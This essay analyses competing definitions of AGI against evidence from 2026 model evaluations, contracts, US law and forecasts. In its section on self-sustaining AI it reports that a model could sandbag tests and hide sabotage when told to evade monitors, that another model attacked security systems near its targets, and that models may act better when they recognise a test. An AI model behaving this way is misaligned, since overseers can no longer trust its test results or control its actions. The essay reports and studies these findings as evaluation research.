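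The division isn't simply between subjects, because Astra's best biology result in the table involves long, independent work with software, which hacking also requires. A plausible explanation is that Astra became much better at long computer tasks and only slightly better informed about biology.

### The evidence for Astra's hacking ability

To reach OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity, a model must be able to either exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

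OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, some standard tools and an objective. They supervised it for safety but weren't allowed to contribute ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack, though the experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra also found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of a hardened operating system, which took it less than 12 hours.

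These results are impressive, but one browser and one operating system are a small sample for a condition that requires "many" systems. Irregular observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The two sets of results need not conflict, since the targets and conditions differed, but they show that the Critical rating involves judgment. OpenAI had good reason to be cautious, because underrating a dangerous model would do more damage than overrating a safe one.

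Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, is weaker evidence. OpenAI reports that in one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it used a different one it recalled from its training. OpenAI then built a version of the test with flaws that became public only after the training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol and discovered two previously unknown flaws.

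Irregular's long attack scenarios most closely resemble the multi-stage campaigns that define Cyberwarfare AI. Astra succeeded at least once in 9 of the 10 scenarios, with an average success rate of 59%, while Sol succeeded at least once in 6. These results make it plausible that Astra meets the definition but don't prove it, because a campaign against a power grid would also require knowledge of industrial equipment.

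How much ability customers see depends on their access. OpenAI tested how often Astra would write a demonstration attack for defenders who wanted to confirm that a flaw was real. Astra completed 2.4% of these requests with ordinary access and 92% through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's program for vetted defenders. Anthropic drew the same distinction again in September, when it released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026).

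### Biology without a matching jump

OpenAI's High level in biology covers models that could help novices make known threats. To estimate this ability, the company uses four written tests of laboratory know-how and compares the model with experts. Astra scored 56% on 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, while an expert at the 80th percentile would score about 31%. On a test about errors in published laboratory procedures, it scored 41%, below the expert threshold of 54%. It passed the threshold on three of the four tests after OpenAI adjusted for refusals.

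One of those three results depends on the adjustment. Astra correctly answered 38 of 60 questions (63%) about practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, below the 80% threshold. It declined to answer 16 others fully, but OpenAI counts all 16 as correct, which raises the score to 90%. Astra would reach the threshold if it could have answered 10 of them correctly. That seems likely, because it got 38 of the other 44 right, but the score doesn't measure its ability directly, since better safety training can make a model look less capable.

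For the Critical level, which is about experts developing new threats, OpenAI uses four tests in which the model predicts the results of laboratory experiments on proteins and viruses. It tested Astra and a version of Astra without the usual training to refuse, and neither reached the required score on any of the tests. On a test of how viruses enter cells, the better version scored 0.45, below the required 0.75. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary, so they may change. The tests also involve only prediction, while Pandemic AI has to produce a pathogen.

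High scores on written tests don't guarantee that a model can help a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial with 153 novices, some of whom could use AI models while the rest had only the Internet. The full set of laboratory tasks was completed by 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the others, or roughly four people and five if the groups were about equal in size. That is too few to rule out a modest effect in either direction, and the models dated from mid-2025, so the trial can't show how much Astra would help.

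Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic presents the model as equal to or better than Claude Fable 5 on many practical tasks. But it is weaker in hacking and biological threats, the areas that cause most concern, partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. Opus 5 is therefore the nearest real counterpart to Maple, and it suggests that developers can choose, to some extent, which abilities occur together.

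The resemblance is limited. Anthropic still treats Opus 5 as having reached its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but not its second. The first threshold concerns known weapons. The company came to the same conclusions about Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Leaving out some training reduced the danger, but not to Maple's level.

### How much AI research Claude does

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It measured this on a scale from the research organization Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means AL4, where AI can do most of a task from start to finish after a general instruction, while a person supervises. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. More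 than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 task types. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each type, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

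Anthropic reported the figure about itself, and its own model did the grading. Claude might overrate its contribution or misread a Slack discussion if the important decision was made elsewhere. Checking one Claude model with another helps less than an outside check would, because both may make the same mistakes. If Anthropic used the same method for both months, bias is less likely to explain the rise from less than 1% to 26%, since a constant bias would affect both figures.

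Recursive AI requires AI to do all of AI research without human input, so the relevant number is the share of work at AL5. In August, no measured area of Anthropic's research had reached that level. The 26% therefore doesn't mean that Claude is a quarter of the way to Recursive AI, and the first quarter of the tasks might also be the easiest.

The figure also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the research would take 74% of the time and run about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. The actual gain could be larger because Claude also speeds up work it doesn't lead, or smaller because people need time to supervise it.

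Anthropic's other statements are consistent with this. In July, the company wrote that Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, even though Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into its products. In September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of pace with Opus 5.5.

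OpenAI's results support the same conclusion. Its researchers collected 41 bugs from their own experiments, each of which had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. Astra resolved 32 of them (78%), which is better than Sol but below the mark OpenAI associates with its High level for self-improvement. Astra also beat Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model, though OpenAI notes that this doesn't show Astra can design and run training at the scale of OpenAI's best models.

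Models have become very good at some parts of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. The success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. But in this kind of task, someone else has already chosen the question and designed the experiment. Recursive AI would have to do both. Cunningham and colleagues show that even then, progress would not necessarily accelerate.

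### Whether any system can maintain itself

No published result tests all three conditions for Self-Sustaining AI together, but there is some evidence about how long systems can work, what they depend on and whether they resist control.

METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks that take a skilled person "at least" 16 hours, which Anthropic cites as close to the limit of what METR can measure. This figure doesn't measure how long the model stays in operation, and a model can easily run for a long time if someone else maintains the servers. On September 29, OpenAI described always-on agents called "dots" that use Astra. An always-on agent can work around the clock and still depend on a customer keeping their subscription.

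Raj reports that Anthropic has around 30,000 AI agents working on its most-used research platform at any time. An online monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out and blocks about one in 47,000. These agents resemble Larch, the hypothetical AI researcher whose owner pays the electricity bill. They do a great deal of useful work, but the company provides their computers and can stop them.

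The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models separately on the steps a system would have to complete to copy itself to other computers. By late 2025, it had found rapid improvement on simplified versions of these steps. Passing them one at a time in a test environment is much easier than completing the whole sequence in the real world, where companies check customers' identities and shut down suspicious accounts.

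The evidence on the last condition, defending its existence, differs for ability and disposition. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI concludes that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. But in another experiment, OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks with decoy targets nearby, to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

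Astra therefore seems more able than Sol to escape supervision but less inclined to try. Astra is closer to the definition than Sol if "defend its existence" refers to an ability, but may be further away if it refers to a disposition. Both experiments are OpenAI's, and neither directly tests survival. The ability to do badly on purpose also makes the second result less certain, because a model that recognizes a test might behave better in it. OpenAI lists awareness of being tested as a limitation of its alignment results.

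### Effects on work

Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a benchmark of workplace automation, according to OpenAI figures collected by the AGI Society. These tests are more relevant to jobs than games are. But a system could do well on both without being cheaper than an office worker, and neither tests physical work such as fixing a roof or lifting a patient.

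A large effect of AI on output should appear first in software, because AI already writes so much code. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code and persuade people to use the product. Some of the extra code may also have improved existing software without leading to a new release.

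Anthropic's experience is similar. Claude writes most of the company's code, but research still has not doubled in speed. Doing more of one task often moves the delay to the next one.

No current system meets the definition of Replacement AI, because human labor isn't obsolete. Employers still pay people to do most kinds of work.

### How closely the properties go together

The evidence supports a loose connection between general ability and potential for misuse. When Astra was released, it was the best model on ARC-AGI-3. It was also the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity. The same improvements in planning and persistence probably contributed to both results. Someone who knew only about Astra's general ability would have been right to suspect that it was dangerous at hacking.

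But the same person would have been wrong to expect Critical ability in biology or automated AI research. Between February and September 2026, OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cybersecurity, while its new flagship still fell short of High in self-improvement. Opus 5 shows that a developer can also deliberately weaken the connection between general progress and dangerous abilities. General progress is therefore a good reason to test a model for these abilities, but it can't replace the tests.

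These gaps matter even if they are temporary, because safeguards, research plans and jobs depend on what systems can do in the meantime. A defender of bundling might reply that the models of 2028 will perhaps meet most of the definitions, and that the order in which they did so will then seem unimportant. That may be true, but if a model can already break into browsers, the two years before then still matter.

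The verdicts below are based on evidence available in early October 2026. An asterisk marks a result that a developer reported about its own model. A "not met" verdict is less certain than a "met" verdict, because a model that has an ability may still fail a test if the testers don't find the right tools or instructions. OpenAI describes its own evaluations as a lower bound for this reason.

| Kind | Evidence | Verdict |
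|---|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Astra missed the bar on all four tests for OpenAI's Critical level in biology*; Opus 5 is below Anthropic's second threshold* | Not met |
| Cyberwarfare AI | Astra broke into a browser and a hardened operating system*; it succeeded at least once in 9 of Irregular's 10 long attack scenarios | Met if OpenAI's Critical level is enough; not proven for critical infrastructure |
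| Self-Sustaining AI | Agents run on computers that companies pay for and control; testers have examined only separate steps | Not testable as defined, because nobody can observe "indefinitely"; no system has shown all three conditions |
| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | GPT-5 scored 57%; Astra has no published AGI Score | Not met by GPT-5; untested for Astra |
| AGI (ARC Prize) | Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the set-up | Not established; ARC Prize doesn't claim it |
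| Recursive AI | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research, but no measured area is fully autonomous*; Astra is below High in self-improvement* | Not met |
| Superintelligence | Astra failed to fix 9 of 41 research bugs that people had fixed*, and scored below strong experts on laboratory procedures* | Not met |
| Replacement AI | Coding activity rose far more than software releases; people still do most physical work | Not met |

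## What happens when a definition is used in contracts, laws and forecasts

Some of the disagreement about AGI comes from people wanting a definition for different purposes, and a definition that works well for one can work badly for another. A judge who has to decide whether one company still owes another a share of its revenue can't write "not established" and wait for better tests, as a researcher can when the evidence is unclear.

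### Four purposes

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 paper by J. E. Aguilera Briones, names four purposes for a definition of AGI. Adjudication, or settling claims, requires a definition that lets independent evaluators reach the same verdict on a system and that interested parties can't manipulate. Coordination requires only a shared vocabulary. Forecasting works best when the definition describes an event that measurable trends can help predict. The fourth purpose is to trigger protection before a dangerous system does any harm.

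Vagueness can help with coordination. Two governments could promise to warn each other about "systems approaching AGI" even if one is thinking of test scores and the other of unemployment. In a contract, the same words would make a lawsuit likely, because each side would claim its own reading was the agreed one.

A forecaster might define AGI as a score of 180 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anyone could check the score, and forecasters could extrapolate from the index's past growth. But hardly anyone would accept 180 as the point where general intelligence begins, and a company with a financial stake in whether AGI had been reached could train its models for the benchmarks behind the index.

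A test meant to give early protection can tolerate more false alarms than one used to settle claims. Suppose 20 new models come out and two of them are dangerous. A strict test flags only one of the dangerous models, while a loose test flags both, along with six safe ones. A safety agency would probably choose the loose test, since missing a dangerous model is worse than inspecting six safe ones. But if each flag ended a billion-dollar payment, six wrong flags would be unacceptable.

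Aguilera Briones evaluates definitions by how well they settle claims that AGI has arrived, arguing that contracts, regulations and investments depend on yes-or-no verdicts. This is a good reason for contracts but a weaker one for safety rules, which can refer to specific dangerous abilities without mentioning AGI. Aguilera Briones accepts that safety research can proceed without the label.

### Five criteria and an audit

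The paper rates each definition low, partial or high on five criteria. The table shows its ratings for the cognitive definition behind the AGI Score and the economic definition in OpenAI's charter.

| Criterion | Question | AGI Score | OpenAI's charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testability | Can competent evaluators turn the definition into a test and agree on the result? | High | Partial |
| Generality | Does it require a breadth that nobody can narrow after seeing a system's results? | High | Partial |
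| Autonomy | Does it specify whether a system has to act on its own? | Partial | Partial |
| Comparison | Does it specify whom or what the system has to match? | High | Partial |
| Stability | Would the same rule give a comparable verdict years later? | Partial | Partial |

The charter gets only a partial rating for generality because whoever applies it can choose which occupations count. It requires "highly autonomous" systems but gives no condition that an evaluator could check. It compares systems with human workers without specifying the quality or cost of the work. The AGI Score does better on comparison because its standard is a well-educated adult. It does less well on autonomy, since it doesn't specify whether answering prompts is enough, and on stability, since its designers can still change the tasks and weights.

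Aguilera Briones rates the AGI Score's testability as high, based on a century of standardized human testing, but a partial rating seems more accurate. Under the paper's rules, a definition rates high if others can in principle reproduce the result, and partial if the procedure leaves an important boundary open. People grade the AGI Score by hand and may arrive at different totals.

Such disputes matter because one author selected the definitions, wrote the rules and assigned all the ratings. Nobody has independently tested whether other evaluators would assign the same ratings, and the author presents the argument as plausible, not validated. The author deliberately gives no total score, and a low rating means only that a definition is bad at settling claims. The charter's partial ratings are a smaller problem if OpenAI wants the charter mainly to unite staff and donors behind a mission.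 The AGI Score could be useful to forecasters because it is a number that can rise over time, if somebody keeps publishing it. Neither definition is well suited to early protection, because a program that designs viruses could fail to meet either one.

The paper also audits who controls each definition, without turning the answers into a rating.

| Audit question | AGI Score | OpenAI's charter |
|---|---|---|
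| Who wrote it? | A large group from many institutions, some with ties to AI laboratories or safety organizations | OpenAI |
| What interests depend on it? | Professional and organizational ones, with no documented financial stake in a verdict | Financial and contractual ones, which could favor an early or a late verdict |
| Who certifies that a system qualifies? | The group, with its own tests | Nobody in particular |
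| Is there an outside check or appeal? | Not yet | No |
| Who can revise it? | Psychologists can revise the underlying theory, and the group can revise the tests | OpenAI, by a procedure it hasn't disclosed |

Announcing AGI could help OpenAI raise money, while denying that it has built AGI could postpone regulation. These interests are a reason to have someone else apply the charter's definition when the decision has consequences, though they don't make the definition wrong. Microsoft eventually got such an arrangement.

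### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's public wording from that announcement onward. Under the clause, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI stood to gain from ending those rights. According to Fortune (2025), it alone could decide when it had achieved AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would make that decision too early.

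The charter's definition is too loose for such a contract, and a 2023 agreement reportedly replaced it with the $100 billion profit threshold. In the account that Willison quotes, OpenAI's systems needed only "the ability to generate" the profits, so someone would have had to judge a sales forecast to decide whether the systems met the threshold.

On October 28, 2025, the two companies published new terms, under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Several rights and payments depended on AGI. The companies amended the agreement again in April 2026.

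| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, covering models built after AGI; exclusive rights until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| Access to OpenAI's models for other companies' software | Only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, until AGI | Through any cloud provider |
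| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Expert panel | Verifies a declaration by OpenAI | Not mentioned |

The panel was an improvement because OpenAI could no longer end its payments just by announcing AGI. Under the published terms, however, only OpenAI could declare AGI, so the panel protected Microsoft against an early declaration but not a late one. A late declaration could also have mattered to Microsoft, because any models it built with OpenAI's technology in pursuit of AGI faced computing limits until OpenAI declared AGI.

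The announcement didn't name the panel's members or give the definition they would use. A joint statement in February 2026 said that the "contractual definition of AGI" remained the same but didn't reveal it.

In the April statement, Microsoft wrote that OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports this. That is probably right for the main commercial terms, but the quoted phrase applies to the revenue-share payments, and the statement doesn't mention AGI, the panel or Microsoft's rights to research methods. The private text could still contain an AGI condition.

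The change in terms mattered when Brockman said "Welcome to the AGI era" at the launch of Astra. Under the October 2025 terms, lawyers might have argued over whether this was a formal declaration, and if it was, the panel would have had to rule on Astra. A ruling in OpenAI's favor would have ended the revenue share. Under the April 2026 terms, Brockman's statements about AGI don't affect the payments.

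Microsoft and OpenAI, with billions of dollars at stake, chose a date and a cap over a condition that depended on AGI. This is good evidence that dates are easier to use, at least between partners who want predictable income, but much weaker evidence that nobody can define AGI well enough for a contract. The April statement reports no ruling by the panel, so the contractual definition may never have been applied to a real case. The companies may also have had other motives. The Decoder cites a report that they renegotiated because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would violate their agreement. The published summaries don't show how much the difficulty of defining AGI contributed.

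Altman and Satya Nadella reportedly worked out the changes in a few weeks. Aguilera Briones points out that countries which adopt other people's definitions cannot renegotiate them in this way, because they have no say when the companies revise them. A worker or a small company likewise cannot renegotiate a bad definition in a law.

### AGI in American law

The US defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, enacted in December 2025, uses the term "artificial general intelligence" without defining it. Section 1535, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), requires the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee on advanced AI, whose duties include developing policy for systems "that approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The term appears four times in the list of duties, but the section defines only "artificial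 intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem".

Elm, the hypothetical system that knows a great deal but forgets everything between sessions, would be a borderline case. Its AGI Score is 90%, so it could be said to "approach" AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it. It is much further from AGI by Chollet's definition because it learns new skills so slowly. The act doesn't specify which definition applies.

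The duty covers only systems "more advanced than any existing" advanced AI systems, which creates a second problem. If "existing" means existing in December 2025, Astra could qualify. If it means existing when somebody reads the act, no system qualifies once it has been built, because it can't be more advanced than itself, so the committee would plan only for future systems.

An earlier Senate bill would have named the group the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. The summary in Congress Docket's *A bill to require the Secretary of Defense to establish the Artificial* describes AGI as AI systems potentially "matching or exceeding human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow AI. Elm would probably meet that description, since forgetting affects only some tasks. The bill's own text may differ from the summary.

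The lack of a definition causes few problems in section 1535. The committee meets at least every three months, analyzes trends and adversaries, and must report to Congress by January 31, 2027. The section expires at the end of that year. A vague term is good enough for this kind of coordination because the section imposes no duty on the company that makes Elm, and the committee can study Elm without deciding whether it is AGI. If Congress used the same words in a law banning AGI exports, the company would need to know whether Elm was AGI before exporting it.

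The European and Californian laws discussed earlier avoid this problem by using their own categories, so their drafters did not have to define AGI.

### "Super Intelligence" as an official name

On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in reports, websites and other non-statutory documents. One reason given in the order, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, is that the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities".

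The order defines Super Intelligence as "the technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in an existing federal statute, as quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'*. According to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, that statute covers machines that pursue objectives set by people and produce "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Such systems take in information about their surroundings, use automated analysis to turn it into models, and work out options from the models.

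A spam filter seems to meet every part of the order's definition of Super Intelligence. People give it the objective of catching junk mail, and it learns a statistical model from old messages, predicts whether a new one is junk and moves it to another folder. A simple thermostat that turns on the heating below 18 degrees probably doesn't meet the definition, because it builds no model. The spam filter is nowhere near superintelligence as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, since all it does better than people is sort mail quickly.

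The definition works as a replacement for the old word in government documents because it covers exactly the same things. But people may read those documents with the usual meaning of "Super Intelligence" in mind. An agency that reports using Super Intelligence to process passport applications may have installed nothing new. An analyst who searched federal websites for the term would find that its use had soared in a single week, even though no system had changed.

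The definition may also be temporary. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the president's science adviser has 60 days, or until November 28, to propose a definition for Congress to enact. The adviser must consider whether the new definition should modify or replace the statutory definition of AI. A narrower definition could bring "super intelligence" closer to its usual meaning, but it would no longer cover everything "AI" did, and agencies would need another term for systems such as spam filters.

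Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the passages quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* don't define "super intelligence". They commit companies to monitor their models, check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes these as commitments for companies that develop and deploy "frontier models", so the term "super intelligence" may have no effect on what the accord requires.

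If Google made Elm, Elm would presumably count as a frontier model whether or not anyone considered it superintelligent. Rowan, the small hypothetical program that designs viruses, is harder to classify. The accord's controls cover biological threats, but a program with 2 billion parameters is hardly at the frontier of general AI, and its maker may not have signed. The signatories could also disagree about how to check a model that the accord clearly covers. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets up no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. The accord is voluntary, so a company that interprets it narrowly faces no legal penalty.

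### Why forecasts of AGI give different dates

In the July 2026 list of AGI questions on Metaculus, a website that collects predictions from the public, the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) that the median expert on its panel put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

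These forecasts concern three different events. The Metaculus conditions in the table are those the site set in the early 2020s.

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Forecasting Research Institute's AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date | August 2028 | October 2032 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Conversation | Pass a text-only Turing test | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who try to expose it | No separate test |
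| Knowledge and reasoning | Beat three-quarters of students on the SAT's mathematics section; score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject; solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | Outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Other skills | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions, given a suitable robot body | None |

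A single system must meet all the conditions in a column. Metaculus rules out a collection of separate programs by requiring, for example, that the system be able to explain its answers.

Elm could meet the second definition without meeting the first, although the names of the first two columns suggest that they are steps on one scale. It knows enough for the exams and the programming problems, its memory lasts through a two-hour conversation, and it could assemble the car if its training covered robot control. But it might fail the first definition because it could need far more than 100 hours to learn an unfamiliar game. It would not meet the institute's definition either, because a lawyer who forgot every client overnight would not be among the best tenth of the profession.

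A system could meet either the institute's definition or Metaculus's second one without meeting the other. It could outperform nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers and still be unable to assemble a model car. It could also pass Metaculus's four fixed tests and be far from replacing a good accountant. The second case seems more likely, since recent models do best on exam questions and short programming problems, and this probably explains part of the gap between 2032 and 2050.

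The rules for deciding also differ. Metaculus can resolve its questions by comparing test results with fixed thresholds, which is good for forecasting, but somebody has to run the tests. If a system could meet every condition in 2027 but nobody tried it on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* until 2028, the date would partly reflect when somebody ran the test. The institute instead asks whether most members of its panel will agree that AGI exists, so members have to predict one another's judgment as well as the technology. A panel can disregard a lucky test result, but two panels might disagree about the same system, as two expert panels for OpenAI and Microsoft might have.

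The panel's 2050 date assumes that AGI will arrive before 2100, and the panel's median chance of that was 80%. If one person held both median views, they would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%, and the chance would reach 50% only after 2050. Metaculus's dates don't assume that AGI will arrive by a deadline, so the gap is wider than 18 years when both forecasts are put on the same basis.

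Some of the gap comes from who answered. About 1,800 forecasters contributed to the first Metaculus question and about 1,900 to the second, and anyone interested could join. The institute selected its panel and surveyed it in April and May 2026, at least two months before the date of the Metaculus list. Comparisons within each organization partly separate the effect of the definition from the effect of the forecasters. The four-year gap between the two Metaculus dates comes mostly from the definitions, since both groups come from the same site, though not everyone answered both questions. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave the institute a median of 2047. The three-year gap between them and the experts comes from the forecasters, because both groups used the same definition.

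Forecasts can differ by decades depending on the definition. In 2023, AI Impacts put its two economic definitions to researchers from a single sample and got dates 69 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, most of which was drafted by language models and checked by researchers, reports that asking about the same definition in different ways can move estimates by 10 to 15 years. It also finds that even colleagues with similar training still disagree considerably when they use the same definition and information. A shared definition would therefore narrow the range of forecasts but would not eliminate disagreement.

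To measure how much each cause contributes to the gap between 2032 and 2050, someone would have to ask both groups both questions. The two dates in italics below are invented.

| | Metaculus's "first general AI system" | Forecasting Research Institute's AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus forecasters | 2032 | *2040* |
| Institute's experts | *2038* | 2050 |

In this example, the two definitions give dates 8 years apart for one group and 12 years apart for the other. The two groups' dates differ by 6 years under one definition and 10 under the other. If the invented dates were 2048 and 2034 instead, nearly all of the gap would come from the definitions, and the two groups would hardly disagree about AI.
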